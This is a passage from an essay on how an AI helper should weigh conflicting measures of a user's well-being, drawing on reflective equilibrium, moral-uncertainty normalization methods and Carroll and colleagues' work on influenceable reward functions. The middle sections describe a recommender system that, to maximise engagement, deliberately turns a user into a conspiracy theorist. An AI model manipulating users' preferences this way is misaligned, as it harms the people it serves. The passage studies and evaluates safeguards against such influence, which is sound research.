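The television lock that Dana requests on Sunday and wants opened on Wednesday is an awkward case for the opportunity criterion. Many people would think better of a helper that kept it locked. Justice Everywhere's *Which Option is Best for Me?* suggests a reason, at least for people who acknowledge a problem with self-control. Emmett, the person in its example, makes choices over time that express a value he is committed to, so one should look at the whole pattern instead of at each choice separately. On this view, the helper could keep the television locked even when Dana wants it opened, because practising most evenings expresses her commitment to the piano.

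But suppose Dana asks for the lock to last a year. In March, a friend who has been ill visits and wants to watch the series with her, and the helper refuses to unlock the television. Here it seems the helper should let her choose. Someone who has both reactions might conclude that a helper should enforce a lock only while Dana's reasons for requesting it still apply. That principle would need testing on more cases, including ones where Dana and the helper disagree about whether the reasons still apply.

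### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls called the goal of this back-and-forth reflective equilibrium. When a person's principles conflict with her judgements about cases, she revises whichever she is less sure of, until everything fits together. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had earlier described the rules of logic in a similar way. People justify a rule by showing that it fits the inferences they accept, and justify an inference by showing that it fits the rules. Goodman admitted that this was circular but thought the circle was virtuous.

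This method is better than defining informed agreement as whatever Dana answers, because a principle can fail under it. Someone who began by judging only by opportunity, for example, might give that up after thinking about the lock. The method also favors informed agreement less than one might expect. It ends with a criterion that Dana endorses on reflection, but that criterion might be that only feelings matter, and she would then judge her evenings by her ratings.

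Its weakness is that people can reach different results and have no further test to choose between them. A hedonist can keep satisfaction as the only criterion and explain away the reluctance to enter the machine, while someone else can trust that reluctance and conclude that satisfaction isn't enough. Each may hold fully coherent views, yet they may disagree about whether the series was good for Dana.

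The judgements the method uses also vary with context. The wording of the Asian disease problem changed most people's judgement about the case. Franklin and colleagues say that when thought experiments bring people's preferences into conflict, people often resolve the conflict inconsistently, depending on their circumstances and the framing of the issue. They add that people also seem to want their ethics to be consistent, which gives them a reason to keep working towards consistency. But Dana could work out a consistent view in the morning and find in the evening that some of the judgements behind it no longer seem right.

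### The problem of the criterion

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a similar difficulty about knowledge, which he called the problem of the criterion. We seem to need a criterion to tell which of our beliefs count as knowledge, but we also seem to need examples of knowledge to test whether the criterion is right. Chisholm thought one could start from the examples, start from a criterion, or become a sceptic. He started from the examples and admitted that this begged the question.

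To test a criterion, Dana must already know which evenings went well, but knowing that requires a criterion. One can start from general principles, as Lecouteux and Mitrouchev do with their axioms, or from examples, such as the machine and the lock. People trying to agree on a criterion must also start from one or the other. A higher standard for choosing between these starting points would itself need support, so adding standards doesn't end the regress.

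Starting from examples is reasonable if one is surer of them than of any theory, but the surest examples often fit all the criteria. Luke is glad of the reminder to take his medication, presumably feels better for taking it and loses no options, so his case does not help to choose between them. The criteria give different verdicts on the machine and the lock, and these cases count against using satisfaction alone or opportunity alone. Mary would be content with whichever health plan she was given, so her case shows that informed agreement alone can leave a choice unsettled. Someone who accepts all of these judgements will need more than one criterion, but could still give them almost any weights.

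## Comparing strategies without choosing a criterion

Some comparisons between strategies don't depend on how the criteria are weighted. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. In Dana's invented table, asking, tracking enjoyment and deferring to choice all dominate the fixed default, the helper that sets up the same plan every night. Asking, for example, beats it by 80% to 40% on informed agreement, by 6.0 to 5.0 on satisfaction and by two to one on the number of options. Someone who cares only about these three criteria has no reason to choose the fixed default, however they weigh them.

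Dominance can't rank the other three strategies, because each of them scores highest in one column. Even the result that tracking dominates the fixed default relies on counting options. Tracking and the default both leave Dana one option, so they tie if only the number of options matters. But if tracking gives her the series and the default gives her the piano, neither set contains the other, so Sugden's criterion doesn't rank them and tracking no longer dominates the default.

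### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is the closest formal treatment of the problem. It covers AI systems that can change what a person wants, so the standards in conflict are the person's own evaluations at different times.

AI researchers usually model an agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. Carroll and colleagues add a person's cognitive state, θ, meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the world. If one policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by every reward function the person could come to have,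 the agent can follow it. Otherwise someone has to decide which reward functions count.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. His two reward functions are:

| | Show the content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

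Suppose the system adds up the rewards Bob would give at each step, based on his preferences at that step. Over two steps, showing him the content earns −100 + 100 = 0, and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he strongly objects when it starts. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise total engagement have roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

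They compare eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluation counts. The table assumes that Bob starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at each step | Shows the content | Can reward changing him |
| Final | Bob's at the end | Shows the content | Ignores what he wanted earlier |
| Initial | Bob's at the start | Nothing | Can lock in his first preferences |
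| Natural shifts | Bob's as they would have developed without the system | Nothing | Gives up on improving on that development |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each step, but the system may not alter how he develops | Nothing | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Nothing | Misses long-term harm |
| Privileged | One version of Bob that someone considers correct | Depends on the version | Someone must choose the version |
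| ParetoUD | Every version's, compared with inaction | Nothing | Often allows only inaction |

Several of the objectives that leave Bob alone do badly elsewhere. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the initial objective keeps him one. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial evaluation pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, unhappy. The myopic objective fails with clickbait, which gets a better reaction than ordinary news at first but leaves people disillusioned with everything the system shows them afterwards.

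### A test that every version of Bob accepts

The last objective in the table starts from a cautious idea. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward expected from policy π when the same R_θ judges every step. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could come to have.

If a policy passes, no version of the person would have preferred the system to do nothing. ParetoUD requires a policy that passes and that cannot be replaced by another passing policy that is better for some version of the person and worse for none.

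For Bob, only inaction passes the test. Over three steps, natural Bob gives inaction a total of 30. If the system shows him conspiracy theories even once, his total falls to −100 + 10 + 10 = −80, so every policy that does so fails. Influenced Bob gives inaction −300 and would give constant conspiracy theories +300, but inaction still passes because the test compares each policy with inaction, which can't be worse than itself.

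Most people would be happy with that result for Bob. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while she is tired and welcomes once she is energised. Her example uses the same numbers as Bob's, so again only inaction passes. Yet many people would approve of the nudge, while others would say the trainer should respect her wish to be left alone. The mathematics can't resolve this disagreement, because any rule based only on the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike.

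The test also requires someone to decide what counts as inaction. This is difficult for a recommender system, which has to show people something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, because a site that ranked posts by users' votes would probably show it. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Inaction is also hard to define for Dana's helper, because the next episode of the series may start by itself if the helper does nothing.

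Kanwal and Tran add that the right comparison depends on the setting. For an educational system, it might be what a human tutor would have done. They also point out that comparing a system's effects with those of no intervention is a reasonable way to limit manipulation, but insufficient when someone's preferences are already developing in a harmful direction, as in addiction. Leaving an addict alone may protect her from the helper but not protect her ability to run her own life.

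### From versions of a person to criteria

The test applies to Dana's criteria only by analogy. Bob's reward functions apply at different times as he changes, whereas informed agreement, satisfaction and opportunity can all be used to judge the same evening at the same time. Informed agreement also depends on which version of Dana is asked, so the problem of changing evaluations arises within that criterion as well as between the criteria. In both cases, though, the test requires a strategy to do no worse than some baseline by any of the standards.

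With the fixed default as the baseline, all three strategies pass, so the test is much less restrictive than it was for Bob. But if the helper did nothing, Dana would decide for herself, which is closer to deferring than to the fixed default. If deferring is the baseline, asking and tracking both fail because they leave her fewer options. None of the three strategies dominates another, so whichever one is the baseline is the only one that passes.

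Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations, so they propose a more structured system that pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being within five constraints. It must not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals and values. When the person looks back at the end, they must still endorse what happened. The system must limit how far and how fast it moves their preferences from a baseline, and it must not worsen factual errors that shape those preferences. Finally, the more uncertain its estimate of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

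For Dana, this approach would replace weights with minimum standards. If a designer requires at least 60% informed agreement and two options, and then chooses the strategy with the highest satisfaction, asking wins. If the designer lowers the requirements to 50% and one option, tracking wins. If they raise the requirement to three options, only deferring qualifies. Minimum standards may be easier to discuss than weights, but they decide the result just as completely. Kanwal and Tran accept that setting their limits involves value judgements, and say the framework is partly meant to make those judgements explicit.

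*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a whole population, and studies how the strength of an AI system's alignment interacts with a changing environment and with differences between people. This matters for a company choosing one helper for millions of users, but it adds disagreements between people to the conflicts among Dana's own preferences.

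### Three ways to combine the columns

If dominance leaves three strategies, a designer could try to combine the columns into one score. Percentages, ratings and numbers of options have different units, so the usual first step is to rescale each column from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest in column) / (highest in column − lowest in column).

The table gives each strategy's rescaled scores, their sum and its largest regret. A strategy's regret on a criterion is how far its rescaled score falls below the best one on that criterion.

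| Strategy | Informed agreement | Satisfaction | Opportunity | Sum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| Tracking enjoyment | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Deferring to choice | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| Fixed default | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Deferring does best when the scores are added together. Adding them means giving the criteria equal weight and assuming that a gain on one can make up for a loss on another, so deferring's large lead on opportunity compensates for its poor satisfaction score.

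Minimax regret, the rule of choosing the strategy with the smallest maximum regret, favours asking. Leonard Savage introduced it in 1951 for decisions where someone can't assign probabilities to the possibilities, which here are the different criteria that might be right. Because the rule guards only against the worst mistake, asking gets no credit for its perfect score on informed agreement beyond having zero regret on that criterion. Using the rule also means treating a fall from best to worst as equally serious on every criterion.

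A majority vote avoids the rescaling by comparing strategies two at a time and choosing the one that does better on more criteria. Asking beats tracking on informed agreement and opportunity, and beats deferring on informed agreement and satisfaction, so it wins both comparisons two to one. But the vote gives asking's half-point lead over deferring on satisfaction the same weight as deferring's three-option lead on opportunity. The result also depends on which criteria the designer includes. If the designer adds the number of options Dana still has at nine o'clock, and deferring wins on that too, asking and deferring tie. If the designer also adds how rarely the helper interrupts her, deferring probably wins.

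More strangely, the sum's winner depends on whether the comparison includes the fixed default, which nobody should choose because all the other strategies dominate it. If the designer deletes the default and rescales the columns, the sums become 1.50 for asking, 1.33 for deferring and 1.00 for tracking, so asking replaces deferring as the winner. The default had set the bottom of the scale for informed agreement and satisfaction. Removing it narrows the range of those columns, so asking's combined lead over deferring in them grows from 0.70 to 0.92. Deferring's lead on opportunity stays at 0.75 because tracking, like the default, leaves Dana only one option.

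A comparison satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if adding or removing another option never changes how two options rank against each other. The sum violates this condition. A designer who used it could clearly prefer deferring to asking, then reverse that preference on learning that an obviously inferior helper was no longer available. The designer's preferences would then depend on context, which is what made Dana's preferences hard to serve.

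### What moral uncertainty adds

Philosophers have studied a similar problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the simplest answer, My Favorite Theory, as following whichever theory you find most likely. Dana might likewise follow the criterion she has most confidence in. If she is 40% confident in satisfaction and 30% in each of the others, she chooses tracking. But if she then splits satisfaction into enjoyment as she lives it and enjoyment as she remembers it, with 20% confidence in each, neither comes first, even though she has only changed how she divides up the criteria.

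A popular alternative is to weight each theory's verdicts by one's confidence in it and add up the results. This requires a way to compare how much is at stake under different theories. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose that theories a person finds equally likely should have "equal say" in her decisions. They also suggest, more tentatively, that their methods could help combine goods with no common measure, such as people's well-being and the environment. Dana's case may be more like that, since she could think all three criteria matter rather than being unsure which one is correct.

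Rescaling from 0 to 1 is one way to give theories an equal say, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that it favours theories that put almost everything into two categories. They imagine Sophie, who has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She could save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. After rescaling, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as the ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she shouldn't lie. Informed agreement on a single evening has the same all-or-nothing form, because Dana either endorses the plan or doesn't. If a designer rescaled the criteria separately for each evening, over everything that could happen, her not endorsing one evening's plan would count as much as the difference between the best and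 worst evenings she could have.

They prefer to equalise the variance, which measures the spread of all the scores, not just the distance between the highest and lowest. For Dana's four strategies, this puts asking slightly ahead of deferring, by 1.37 to 1.31, which reverses the result of the original sum even though the scores and the equal weights haven't changed. Someone could object that fairness entitles people, but not theories, to equal influence. If a criterion implies that little is at stake in how Dana spends an evening, perhaps it should have little influence on the result.

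Variance scaling can also depend on irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a fifth helper plays a car alarm all evening and scores 0% on informed agreement and 0 on satisfaction, with one option. Nobody would choose this helper, but adding it to the table makes deferring beat asking by 2.74 to 1.75. The alarm increases the spread of the informed agreement and satisfaction columns, which shrinks asking's scaled leads in both. The minimax regret choice also changes, because the largest regret falls to 0.27 for deferring and stays at 0.75 for asking. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) even uses failures of independence to identify when a decision-maker perceives ambiguity.

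*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) found the same effect in a trolley problem, where an agent can divert a trolley so that it harms fewer people. Adding a "doomsday" action that would harm a huge number of people often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, although the agent never chose doomsday. Opposing doomsday used up more of utilitarianism's voting power than of the rival theory's, leaving less for the choice between diverting the trolley and doing nothing. Another voting method, Nash voting, gave the same answer with and without doomsday.

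No method of this type avoids the problem entirely. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a rescaling that avoids dominated outcomes and doesn't let one theory dictate the result can't always be independent of irrelevant alternatives, and it can't be immune to lying. Lying isn't a concern when the method compares criteria, but people might lie when they report how strongly they feel. Carroll and colleagues imagine natural Bob exaggerating his objection to conspiracy theories until the total no longer favours influencing him. Influenced Bob could then exaggerate too, and the two could continue indefinitely.

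### Fixing the scale

One response is to fix the scale using every option Dana might ever face, so that deleting one helper makes no difference. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend this for variance scaling. Rescaling for each choice can lead to circular recommendations, because when there are only two strategies, the better one gets 1 and the worse one gets 0 in every column, so adding up the scores amounts to a majority vote. Majority votes can be circular, as they were among Dana's morning, evening and Saturday rankings.

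A fixed scale is hard to choose because the number of options has no natural limit, whereas informed agreement could run from 0% to 100% and satisfaction from 0 to 10. If the scale for options runs from 0 to 10, deferring wins by 1.65 to 1.60, but if it runs from 0 to 20, asking wins by 1.50 to 1.40. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar difficulty for moral theories such as classical utilitarianism, which set no upper limit on how good an outcome can be.

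Applying any of these rules one evening at a time is also risky. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that rules which avoid comparing theories' stakes can recommend a series of choices that is worse, by every theory, than the opposite choices. Majority voting could do this to Dana. Suppose a change to Monday's plan raises informed agreement and satisfaction by one unit each but lowers opportunity by three. A change on Tuesday raises satisfaction and opportunity by one each but lowers informed agreement by three. A change on Wednesday raises informed agreement and opportunity by one each but lowers satisfaction by three. Each change wins by two votes to one, but after all three, every criterion has gained two units and lost three. Checking the three evenings together would reveal the mistake, because making no changes is better by every criterion than making all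 of them.

Another approach is bargaining. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend the intuition that someone torn between moral theories can divide her resources between them in proportion to her confidence in each. Dana could likewise divide her evenings between the three helpers, though someone would still have to decide the shares. Equal shares would average about 63% informed agreement, 6.3 satisfaction and 2.7 options, and none of the three strategies dominates that result.

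An older bargaining rule, from John Nash, selects the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. The scores don't need rescaling, because doubling every number in a column doubles every product, so the ranking stays the same. If Dana's criteria are the parties and the fixed default is the outcome without an agreement, asking gains 40 percentage points, 1 point of satisfaction and 1 option, for a product of 40. Deferring gains 20 percentage points, half a point of satisfaction and 4 options, also for a product of 40. Tracking gains no options, so its product is zero. The tie is an accident of the invented scores, and a different fallback would break it.

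The designer may also be unsure which of these rules to use, and a rule for choosing between them would raise the same question. Some philosophers think this regress defeats the project. Others argue that taking account of more of one's uncertainty is still better, or that the recommendations eventually converge under fairly strong assumptions.

Stating the trade directly may be more useful than applying the rules. If the helper asks instead of deferring, Dana gets 20 more evenings in every hundred that she would endorse and half a point more satisfaction, but gives up three options each evening. She may find that an easy choice, but letting her make it ranks her informed judgement above the other criteria. A designer could instead follow Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who propose judging an AI system by standards that suit its role and that everyone with a stake in it has agreed to. Designers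 could then reasonably make different trades for a practice coach and a television guide. Dana wants one helper for both, so the people setting its standards would still have to decide how much weight to give each role.

### Tests that need no shared scale

Some tests compare strategies only within a column, so they need no weights or common units. One is whether a strategy fails by its own criterion. Asking can fail this way when its questions lead people to accept faulty plans. Tracking can fail this way when Dana returns to something without enjoying it anymore.

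A failure of this kind should trouble even the strategy's supporters, because they chose the standard, but it doesn't rule the strategy out. If the burden of answering questions lowers asking's score on informed agreement to 55%, asking no longer ranks first in any column, but no other strategy dominates it. It gives Dana better evenings than deferring and more options than tracking. Deferring would win on both the sum and the majority vote, but asking would still have the smallest maximum regret, at 0.75, so a designer could choose it as a compromise.

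Another test is whether a strategy is judged better only because it changed the preferences of the person judging it. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's reward function develops under a policy with how it would have developed under inaction. Any difference counts as influence, even if the system caused it by accident. This definition suits Dana's case because a helper can change her tastes even if nobody designed it to.

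A researcher could test for this by randomly giving some people a month with a helper that tracks enjoyment and others a month with one that asks. Afterwards, both groups would try evenings planned by each helper, without knowing which was which. Suppose their average ratings are:

| Who is judging | Evenings planned by tracking | Evenings planned by asking |
|---|---|---|
| People who had the tracking helper | 8.0 | 5.5 |
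| People who had the asking helper | 6.0 | 7.0 |

People who had the asking helper prefer the evenings it plans, but an ordinary study would miss this because it would compare only each helper's score among its own users. Tracking scores 8.0 and asking 7.0, so the study would conclude that tracking is better. That conclusion depends on tastes that people formed while using tracking. Asking has no better claim, since its users may have formed their tastes in the same way. This objection would largely disappear if both groups preferred the evenings planned by tracking. Each group compares the two kinds of evening on its own scale, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that an 8 means the same to both groups.

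The same design works for informed agreement. People who answered the helper's questions and people who didn't could both learn the facts about a set of plans and say which they endorse. If only the people who answered endorse the plans the helper made by asking questions, the questions may have created the preferences that the helper then satisfied.

Failing this test doesn't prove that a strategy is bad. Dana might enjoy the piano only after a month of practice, so her earlier self would be a poor judge of it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI system should ideally follow, from illegitimate ones, which it may be right to ignore. To tell them apart, we need to know what caused the change. If Dana enjoys the piano more because she plays better, her new opinion seems at least as reliable as the old one. If she prefers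 the series because the helper led her to believe, falsely, that she had no talent, her new opinion shouldn't count for much. Many changes will be harder to classify, such as a taste for the series that grew just because it was always on.

Opportunity is the hardest criterion to satisfy by changing Dana, because the number of things she can do doesn't depend on her opinion of them. The designer can still raise the score by counting options more generously. Deferring also does well on influence if the baseline is Dana without a helper, because a helper that leaves her alone changes her very little. But if the streaming service starts the next episode automatically, she may gradually come to prefer the series with or without a helper, and comparing the two situations won't detect that change.
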